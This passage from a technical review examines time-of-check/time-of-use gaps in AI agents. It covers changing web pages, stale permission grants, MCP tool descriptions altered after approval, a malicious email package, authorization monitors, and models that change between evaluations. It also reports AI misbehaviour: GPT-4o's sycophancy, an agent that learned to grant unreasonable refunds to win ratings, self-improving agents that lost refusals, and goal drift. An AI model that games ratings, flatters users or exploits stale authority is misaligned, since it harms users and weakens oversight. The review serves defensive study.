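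$$P_{\max} = \frac{w}{b - a}$$

With a window of 0.13 seconds and reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the formula gives 2.6%. In two sets of 1,000 trials, the simulated attacks succeeded only two and three times, or 0.2% and 0.3%. The formula is only a rough guide because real reasoning times aren't spread evenly over a fixed range, and the remaining window varies too. More importantly, both results assume that the attacker cannot observe when the model finishes. Dean and Hu's file defence depended on a similar assumption, which proved wrong within a year.

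A failure rate of zero also doesn't mean that the agent completed its tasks. The defence cancels the action whenever the records contain a change, and every one of these cases was built or chosen because something on the page changes. Validation tests only whether the page is different, not whether the action now refers to something else. It may therefore stop the agent repeatedly for no good reason on a site with rotating advertisements or a live counter, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Because the defence monitors the page, it also cannot detect that a ticket has sold out on the airline's server until the page shows it.

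### Checking the screen instead of the page

The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* left out the Android and desktop studies of this problem, although they had already appeared. Other studies have followed.

Xu's defence for desktop agents takes a fresh screenshot just before each click. It compares a small square around the click point, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows with their earlier state, and cancels the click if it finds a suspicious difference in any of them. In 180 trials in which something visibly changed in the gap before the click, it stopped every misdirected click and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay.

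Xu also ran 45 trials in which the page's underlying code changed without altering anything visible. The defence stopped only one click, apparently because of an unrelated animation. Jiang and colleagues' monitors check the page's structure, where some invisible changes appear, but they cannot detect a window from another program that covers the browser. Xu therefore recommends checking both the screen and the page.

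In Xu's 30 trials without an attack, all on a quiet desktop, the defence raised no false alarms. Su and colleagues later tested their own version of the method with two different models. On desktop tasks, it reduced the share of stale actions from 17.4% to 12.2% with the larger model. They also tried 49 tasks on web pages that change by themselves, such as live dashboards, games and rotating panels. With the larger model, the protected agent completed 33.3% of these tasks, compared with 39.5% for the unprotected one. With the smaller model, the figures were 32.0% and 34.7%. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

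That explanation is plausible, but the size of the loss is uncertain. In separate runs, Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary unprotected setup in their own software, and it also completed 33.3% of the tasks. Chance may therefore explain much of a difference of five or six percentage points on this benchmark.

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, is meant to identify which changes matter. A small model continuously monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target button is still there and uncovered. Based on the answers, NightWatch can interrupt the main model's reasoning, discard a chosen action, or let the agent look again as soon as the page has settled. With NightWatch, the agent completed 44.2% of the changing-page tasks using the larger model and 34.7% using the smaller one. The smaller model's rate was the same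 without NightWatch. When the researchers turned off only the step that discards actions, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. This is stronger evidence than the success rates because it measures the failure that the step is meant to prevent.

The second check also has to be fast. Su and colleagues tried a watching model more than 30 times as large, which took 7.6 seconds per call, longer than the average gap Xu measured. The agent completed 32.7% of the tasks with this model. Xu rejected a second call to a language model because it would add an estimated five seconds or so to each action.

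*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a different check, in which software separately examines an image of what the agent is about to click and the agent's stated reason for clicking it. A harmless refresh elsewhere on the page should not affect this check. According to Xu, however, whoever deploys the agent has to build and maintain a record of acceptable targets. Also, because the software checks whether the target is suitable, it may well approve a purchase button whose price has just risen.

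### Keeping, restarting or updating an action

After software detects that the page has changed, it still has to decide what the agent should do. Jiang and colleagues leave that decision to the user. The software could instead show the model the new page and ask it what to do, but the page can change again while the model answers.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measures the effect of these changes and separates four moments: the environment changes, an observation of the change reaches the agent's software, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. A "stale" action ignores newer evidence that arrived before the decision became final. An "invalidated" action was right when the decision became final but wrong by the time the application received it. A fresher screenshot can prevent a stale action, but preventing an invalidated one requires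 faster delivery or a prediction of what will change. An agent can also miss an event that vanishes before it looks, or respond correctly but too late.

They built simple tasks, such as clicking on a drifting balloon, and compared three policies: keeping the original action, restarting the model with a new screenshot when something changed, and updating only the outdated part of the action, such as the click position. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model.

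| Change while the model reasons | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would always have hit it, but restarting always missed because the second call to the model took too long. Restarting added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a millisecond. When the screen changed once and then stayed still, restarting worked almost every time.

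Updating did so well partly because Chen and Wang wrote a separate rule for each task, telling the software what to look for and which part of the action to replace. They acknowledge that a more general method would probably need another model, which would bring back some of the delay. Updating also assumes that the intended operation is still right. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses while the model is reasoning, and correcting the position of the click doesn't change the decision from buying to selling. Similarly, software can easily fetch the new price of the plane ticket, but something then has to compare it with the user's limit.

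In one of their experiments, an agent received the same changing observations at the same times under two sets of rules. It succeeded in 96% of trials when its response stayed valid for as long as it reasoned, but in only 29% when the task moved on in the meantime. An evaluation that waits for the agent can therefore overstate how well it will do on a live page.

### Features that browsers could add

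All these defences leave some time between the last check and the action, because an outside program cannot make a browser do both in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose two features that would change this.

One possible defense is for the browser to briefly freeze the part of a page that the agent is acting on. The rest of the page would keep working, but nothing could change a button's label in the frozen part or slide an advertisement over the button.

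The other is a conditional action. The agent would send its click with a description of what it expects to find, such as the button's identity, its position and a compact record of its properties. The browser would click only if the description still matched. Otherwise it would report the mismatch, and the agent would look again. This resembles the Unix call that creates a file only if no file of that name exists.

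A developer has already built a version of the freeze. *Show HN*, a 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, introduces a modified copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. After each action, the browser stops the page's scripts and its drawing on the screen, then sends the agent a screenshot of the frozen page with a list of notable events, such as downloads or permission requests. The developer attributes most browser-agent failures to the model reasoning "from a stale state". The page stays frozen while the model reasons, so this freeze covers far more of the window than the brief one Jiang and colleagues propose.

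Pausing a page for several seconds would annoy a person using it, but it matters less in a browser that only an agent uses. However, the pause does not stop changes outside the browser. The airline can still raise its price and a login code will still expire, and the agent then sees a stable page that is out of date. For data on a server, only the server can check and act in one step, for example by refusing an order above the price the buyer has accepted.

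The conditional click has a narrower weakness. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the browser would check that the relevant parts of the page are unchanged. If those parts included the ticket's price, a rise from 500 dollars to either 550 or 700 would block the purchase. The agent would then have to look at the page and decide again, which is safe but takes several more seconds.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest having a model check, after each action, whether the result matches what the agent planned. This could catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. But it would add another model call to every step, its output could vary from run to run, and it would come too late to prevent a mistaken purchase, such as a ticket.

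## Permissions and tools that change after they are approved

A web page can change in the seconds before an agent clicks, but an agent may also rely on a permission granted weeks earlier. Since then, the task, the agent and the tool may all have changed.

When a user tells an agent not to ask again, the software saves that approval as a lasting rule. It then compares each new request with the saved rules and prompts the user only if none matches. The rule describes an action, such as a command or the use of a tool, but generally doesn't record why the user agreed, so the software can't detect when the reason no longer applies.

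### How much one approval covers

Suppose an engineer's coding agent is tracking down a failing test and asks to run `npm run test`. This command uses npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, to run the project's script named "test". The tests run on her machine and affect nothing outside it, so she agrees and tells the agent not to ask again. The scope of this permission depends on what the software saves.

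| What the grant records | Example | Later requests that need no question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `npm run test` | The same command, even if somebody has rewritten the tests |
| Command prefix | `npm run` | Any script in the project, including one named "deploy" |
| Program | `npm` | Anything npm can do, including installing new packages |
| Tool name | The command-line tool | Any command |
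| Whole session | Full access | Any action until the session ends |

Coding agents differ widely in what they record when a user approves an action and in how long the approval lasts. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them. OpenCode records the exact command, Codex a prefix, Google's Gemini CLI the root of the command (roughly, the program's name), and Goose only the name of the tool. Approvals last for the project in OpenCode and for the conversation in OpenHands.

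A few days later the tests pass, and the engineer asks her agent to deploy the new version to customers. The grant that let it run tests is still active. If that grant covers any command starting with `npm run`, the agent can now deploy without asking her. A grant limited to the exact test command is safer, but the agent may now have the password to the live database, and tests that were harmless without that password may do damage with it.

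In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use a similar step, from testing code to pushing it to a shared repository, to show that a permission can become outdated even when the agent hasn't changed. The model, its software and its list of tools can all stay the same while the work moves to a stage where the next action has more serious consequences.

Narrower grants would help, but users would again face the questions they wanted to avoid, and Zhang and Zhang warn that repeated questions cause consent fatigue. Agents that run on a schedule, with nobody there to ask, have to rely on saved approvals, but Zhang and colleagues found that saved approvals measurably raised the success rate of attacks.

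Approval for a single action can also become outdated before the action is complete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant with a message waiting to be sent when the recipient's contact details change or somebody withdraws consent. The assistant may also have passed part of the job to a second agent, which carries on after the assistant has changed its plan. Checking the original request again would not reveal either problem.

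### Tools altered after approval

Even a narrow, recent permission can become unsafe if the tool it covers changes after approval. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server offers tools to an agent, each with a description in plain language. The model chooses when and how to use a tool based on its description, so anyone who can edit the description can influence what the agent does.

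In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, which they called a "rug pull". Some programs asked for approval when the user installed a tool, often showing only a simplified version of the description. The server could then replace the full description that the model reads.

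Invariant Labs' experiments used tool descriptions that were hostile from the start, so the risk of a later switch is inferred from how the protocol works. The results show how much harm a bad description can do, including by changing how an agent uses tools from a different, trusted server. Invariant Labs proposed showing users the full description and pinning each tool to a fixed version, with a check that its description had not changed. It also released MCP-Scan, a program that looks for descriptions altered since the user first approved them.

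The code editor Cursor had a related flaw on the user's own machine. A Cursor project can list its MCP servers in a configuration file, with a name and a start command for each, and the user approved each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone. Anyone able to edit the file, such as a collaborator on a shared repository, could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking. The old file races also involved changing what a name referred to after it had been checked.

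Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the fix, but the researchers tested it and confirmed that it worked. Any change to an MCP server's definition, even an added space, now makes Cursor ask for approval again. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the flaw's record in the public register of vulnerabilities, lists its severity as 7.2 out of 10. The record classes the flaw as command injection, not as a TOCTOU race, so anyone counting TOCTOU flaws by category would miss it.

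In September 2025, an update added harmful code to a tool that people were already using. Postmark is a service that lets software send email. Somebody copied code from Postmark's own MCP server and published it on npm's public registry as a package named postmark-mcp. Postmark, which was not involved, says the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding the harmful code. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, dates the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi, the security company that reported the problem, found that this version added a single line of code, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

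Users had approved a tool for sending email, and it still sent email after the update, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. The publisher later deleted the package from the registry, but Koi pointed out that installed copies kept running. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, has listed the package since 26 September as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

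The first of the fifteen versions had appeared only two days before the harmful one, so the package had a short track record. The users' first check was also partly wrong from the start, because the package was passed off as Postmark's own. It is unclear how many people were affected. Koi guessed about 300 organisations by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

### Approval tied to a hash

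Software can tie an approval to a tool's contents with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. The software saves the hash when the user approves the tool and computes it again before each use. If the two differ, it refuses to run the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

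The protocol has no built-in way to identify a tool description by its contents or to pin its version, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that the programs connecting to servers don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Cursor's fix doesn't cover changes to tool descriptions, because it applies to the configuration file and the descriptions come from the server.

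*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate that covers an agent's whole set of tools. The certificate contains a hash, $H^{\mathrm{cert}}$, of a list that includes each tool's identifier, version and individual hash. While the agent runs, the software computes the hash of the current list, $H(t)$, and allows access only if

$$H(t) = H^{\mathrm{cert}}$$

Adding, removing or altering a tool changes the hash and ends the access. The list omits the agent's memories and preferences so that ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

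A hash detects changes only in the data used to compute it. For open-source tools, the certificate uses a hash of the source code, which would have exposed the line added to postmark-mcp. A hash of the tool's description would probably have missed it, because the line could be added without changing the description. For closed-source tools, the certificate covers only the public name, version and request format.

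If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the operator can change its code without changing the description the user approved. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool that asks permission to access the internet and change the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider or an intruder changes the program on the server, but the user's software still receives the same description and computes the same hash. *ETDI* proposes that providers sign their tool definitions. A signature shows who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show what the server is running.

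Hashes also don't distinguish trivial changes from serious ones. In Cursor, an added space triggers the same approval request as a new command, and a user who has approved many trivial changes may stop reading the requests. *MCP-38* warns of servers that gradually turn harmful through changes that are each too small to raise an alarm. A hash detects each change, but the user still has to judge whether it is safe, which is hard if the software shows little more than the tool's name.

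A hash of the tools also would not detect the engineer's move from testing to deployment. Zhang and Zhang conclude that an unchanged tool list is neither necessary nor sufficient for an old grant to remain valid.

### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang propose a model called state-bound authorization, which separates the questions of whether an old grant is still valid, how much authority the agent should have now, and how much it can ever have. A monitor outside the agent's control stores the grants and checks each action that could have a protected effect, such as changing a file or contacting a server.

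When the user issues a grant, the grant fixes a ceiling $B$, the full set of effects it can ever allow. It also fixes a starting authority $P_0$ within that ceiling and what Zhang and Zhang call the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change after which the grant may remain valid.

For the engineer's agent, $B$ might consist of editing source files, running local tests and pushing changes to a working branch. The agent starts with the first two. The list of permitted changes might include revising the plan, but not adding tools or starting a deployment.

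If the agent later needs different authority, the software proposes a new set, $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$, and the monitor keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$$

If the proposal is to edit, test, push and deploy, but the engineer's grant doesn't cover deployment, the agent can at most edit, test and push. Only a new grant from the engineer can add deployment. The agent can give up authority at any time, but to gain authority or exchange one kind for another within the grant, it must meet the grant's conditions, such as a record of passing tests.

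The list of permitted changes works independently of the ceiling. If the agent starts a deployment, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only another test run. The engineer can then decide whether the old permission is still appropriate.

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant stale into six kinds:

| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
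|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | A new model, new instructions or an updated memory | Assess the agent again and continue only if the grant allows this change |
| Capability | A new tool, or new code behind an old one | Recalculate the authority, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A new subagent | Give it only what its part of the task needs |
| Stage of the task | From testing to deployment | Require an explicit step before the new stage |
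| Trust | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track where it came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Block actions and require an update from outside the agent |

The ceiling has to be fixed because an agent can often produce the evidence that would increase its own authority. Test results, error rates and work histories frequently come from the agent's own session, so the agent, or an attacker steering it, could make them look better than they are. With a fixed ceiling, the agent can gain at most what is in $B$, which the engineer has already accepted.

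Developers are often advised to give agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang don't object to this below a fixed limit. But if good performance can raise the limit itself, the only guarantee is that the agent's autonomy won't exceed the highest level its own conduct can reach. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the session can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

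An agent's authority also tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because each test it passes continues to count. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing rights that the agent hasn't used recently. This reduces the authority the agent holds most of the time but doesn't tighten the guarantee, since the agent can earn the rights back the same way.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, no series of changes can extend an agent's effects beyond what the user granted. They call this non-amplification. Let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the monitor has verified an action $a$ to be requesting, and $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a)$ the effects that the action really has when the system is in state $S_t$. For every action that the monitor admits,

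$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The first step assumes that an action has no effects beyond those in its request. The monitor checks the second step before it admits the action, and the formula for $P_t$ guarantees the third. Together, the three steps keep every effect within the ceiling.

A fuller version covers several grants and subagents. For a whole run $\pi$,

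$$\mathrm{Effects}(\pi) \subseteq \bigcup_{L \in \mathrm{Granted}(\pi)} \mathrm{Scope}(L)$$

Here $\mathrm{Granted}(\pi)$ contains every ceiling that the user issued during the run, and $\mathrm{Scope}(L)$ is the set of effects that ceiling $L$ covers. The guarantee applies to all the ceilings combined, so it weakens as the user issues more grants. The proof of this version rests on six assumptions:

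1. Each action relies on a single grant, and the monitor never combines two grants to justify it.
2. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
3. The monitor's picture of the system covers everything the agent can currently do. It may overestimate what the agent can do but must not underestimate it.
4. The monitor admits an action only if the action passes all of its checks.
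5. A subagent receives no more authority than its parent has and its own task needs, and the chain of subagents is finite.
6. Neither the agent nor any change to it can alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log, except through an update path that the agent doesn't control.

The assumption that the monitor's picture is up to date is hard to meet, and Zhang and Zhang show that the theorem fails without it. In their example, the agent's software reloads its settings and gains a tool that can use the network, but the monitor receives no notice. The agent then runs the tests, as the grant allows, and the output goes to an outside server. The monitor does not stop this because it is applying its rules, correctly, to an outdated picture. Each further test run can send out more data, so the number of forbidden effects has no limit. Strengthening the other five assumptions would not prevent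 this.

The theorem therefore doesn't solve the TOCTOU problem, and whoever builds the monitor must still keep its information up to date. The same problem arises when a remote tool changes but its description doesn't, unless the monitor restricts what the tool can do instead of trusting the description. The proof also assumes that the state doesn't change between when the monitor allows an action and when the action takes effect.

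Even when every assumption holds, the theorem limits only which effects are possible. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the user intended or do it correctly, and it doesn't prevent leaks. An agent could read a secret under one grant and reveal it in a message sent under another, with each action staying within its own ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling $B$, which guarantees little if set high and interrupts useful work if set low. Calculating everything an agent could achieve by combining permitted actions is also impossible in general, so a real monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes block harmless work. Permitted changes can also combine unexpectedly. For example, a new software library and a later settings change might together open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model. They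 have not yet measured how often grants go stale in practice, or how often their rules would interrupt users unnecessarily.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from the evidence that justified an agent's authority in the first place. In this system, a piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

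$$\mathrm{Valid}(e, t) \land \mathrm{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. An evaluation of version 17 of an agent's software can remain valid, in the sense of being genuine and unexpired, after version 18 replaces it. It may no longer apply, though, because it describes software that the agent has stopped using.

Evidence can also stop applying even if the agent doesn't change. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested on the assumption that the market would be fairly calm. When prices become volatile, the tests no longer support letting the agent trade alone. Depending on the user's policy, the system might then limit it to small simulated orders that a person must approve.

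Shajari's system calculates the agent's current authority from the evidence that still counts, and always keeps it below a ceiling set by the user. Shajari calls Zhang and Zhang's model the closest structural parallel and doesn't claim the ceiling as new. When something changes, Zhang and Zhang's monitor determines whether the old grant remains in force. Shajari's system skips that test and recalculates the authority from current evidence and policy.

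Recalculation alone does not stop an action the system has already approved. Shajari cites a case from OWASP, a publisher of security guidance, in which a user lowers the spending limit after a purchasing agent obtains authorization, but the purchase still goes ahead under the old authorization.

Shajari's remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority. The number, called an epoch, goes up whenever the authority expands or shrinks. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The order can go ahead only if the system approves it again under the new limit.

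Some approvals can lapse without any change in the agent's general authority. An agent might be allowed to place orders of up to $10,000 and have compliance clearance for one $8,000 order. If somebody withdraws that clearance, neither the general limit nor the epoch changes. Shajari therefore adds an optional second version number for conditions attached to individual actions, though the prototype doesn't include it.

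A change can still occur after the numbers are compared but before the trade is made. Shajari writes that checking again just before a call to an outside service "narrows but does not eliminate the race". As with files and web pages, only combining the check and the action would close the gap. A database can check the epoch in the same transaction that records the order. An outside broker would have to check the number itself as it accepted the order. Once a broker that doesn't take part in this scheme irrevocably accepts an order, a later epoch can't undo it.

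Shajari tested the system only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker. Its local gateway rejected orders that carried an old epoch number, but the tests didn't cover the stronger arrangements that would include the broker. The system can start a new epoch only if it observes a change and recognises that it matters. If it misses the change, the epoch stays at 41 and the queued order goes through.

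## AI models and agents that change between evaluations

In Shajari's example, the agent's software moved from version 17 to version 18, so anyone who checked the version could see that the old evaluation no longer applied. Changes to AI models are often harder to spot because a product can keep its name while the developer replaces the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers), its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the software that runs it.

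### New weights under an old name

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the first draft of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, replied that the study had confused behaviour with ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores didn't show that either could tell primes from other numbers. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running when pasted directly into a file. They were right about ability, but software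 that relied on the March format would still have broken in June.

In a later case, nobody disputed that the model had got worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to an updated version of GPT-4o, a model it had launched nearly a year before. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

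OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

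OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked like an improvement alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The company believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours.

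OpenAI's own check was wrong from the start, since nothing suggests that the model became more sycophantic after the tests. But this was a TOCTOU flaw for anyone who had tried ChatGPT in March and still relied on the result, because the name "GPT-4o" had come to refer to a different model. OpenAI expected the update to have a fairly subtle effect and didn't announce it in advance, so these people had no reason to test again. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

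### Changes around an unchanged model

A model can also give worse answers when its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained about Claude, Anthropic's model, and the company traced the complaints to three faults in the software and hardware settings that it used to serve the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

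- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models, for between four and nine days from 25 August.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

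Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for equivalent answers from all of them. A fault in one part of this system could therefore affect one user's request but not another's, even if both asked the same model the same question on the same day. An evaluation that ran only on unaffected servers would miss the fault.

Anthropic ran evaluations during this period, but they missed the decline. The company explained that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*), so a test that scores only the final result can miss errors along the way. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The company had fixes or workarounds in place for all three faults by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public notice,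 *Model output quality* (2025).

Something similar happened with Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Programs that called the model directly were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, after its tests found only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

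The second change was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. From 26 March, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions on Anthropic's own machines. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

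Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited how much the model wrote between tool calls and in its final answers. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. The company later ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line on 20 April.

To address these mistakes, Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Many employees had been trying out a different version from the one customers used, which weakened the earlier checks.

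### Agents that learn from their own work

In all these cases, somebody at the company changed something, but some agents change themselves by saving lessons from earlier tasks, writing new tools, rearranging the steps they follow or even training their own model further. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such self-improvement makes agents less safe even when nobody attacks them or means to cause harm.

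One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and saved notes on what it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, both with and without access to these notes. In a second experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps that a different agent followed when writing code. The table shows how the two agents responded to the harmful requests. The last column gives the results when the researchers added a short instruction telling the first agent to treat its notes only as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

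| Agent and measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from past work: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes from past work: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Improved steps: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Improved steps: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights did not change in either experiment. The notes came from ordinary programming, and the improved steps looked harmless too. The agent now wrote three answers independently and combined them, but when combining them it tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

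The first result is more worrying because the agent had refused almost everything at the start. An evaluation of the same model without its notes would still give a refusal rate of over 99%. Part of the drop in refusals may come from having a lot of text about coding in the prompt, regardless of the lessons it contains. Either way, someone relying on the original evaluation would overestimate how often the agent refuses.

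Shao and colleagues also tracked two kinds of agent over time. They let small models train themselves on problems the models had invented, tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They also tested a customer service agent with a growing memory, giving it ten requests after every ten simulated conversations. Its results stayed stable until they collapsed at conversation 60. The logs showed that, after conversation 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

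A reviewer who tested this agent at conversation 50 would have found no problem and no trend toward one. Ten requests in one simulated setting can't establish how often such jumps happen, but they suggest that the number of days since the last test is a poor guide to how much an agent has changed, since one conversation can change it more than the previous fifty.

The researchers wrote another set of memories by hand, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With these memories, leading models often chose whatever had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the user or the business. Several models did so in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when the agents had no memory. The researchers designed the memories to encourage this mistake, so the figure measures how easily a bad record can mislead an agent. Real agents may rarely build up such a record.

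Their tests of tools are weaker evidence of change because they had no comparable "before" measurement. Agents that wrote a tool and then reused it on a riskier task acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the models may have been this careless all along. The remedies only partly worked. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

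### Goals that shift during a long task

Agents can also change within a single long task. As an agent works, its prompt fills with its earlier actions and their results, so the original instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. The agent may then move away from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift.

In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues measured how far AI agents drifted from their goals while managing simulated investments. They gave each agent an explicit goal, then exposed it to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue the pattern of earlier actions.

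In a 2026 follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, Achyutha Menon and colleagues found that newer models mostly resisted this pressure. Many still drifted when they took over a task from a weaker model that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A vendor that upgrades an agent mid-task may therefore pass the old model's errors to a new model that did well when tested from a fresh start. A short evaluation can't detect either problem, and tasks have been getting longer.

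### What triggers a new evaluation

Company policies and European rules both require developers to repeat some evaluations. The company policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act itself has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

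| Rules | Triggered by time | Triggered by change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A risk report every three to six months | A model that the company judges significantly more capable |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No fixed interval | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or new conditions of use that make the old report inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | A model that may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones |
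| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | A release, a significant update, or anything else that seriously undermines the last assessment |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Certificates from outside assessors expire after four or five years | A "substantial modification" |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework.

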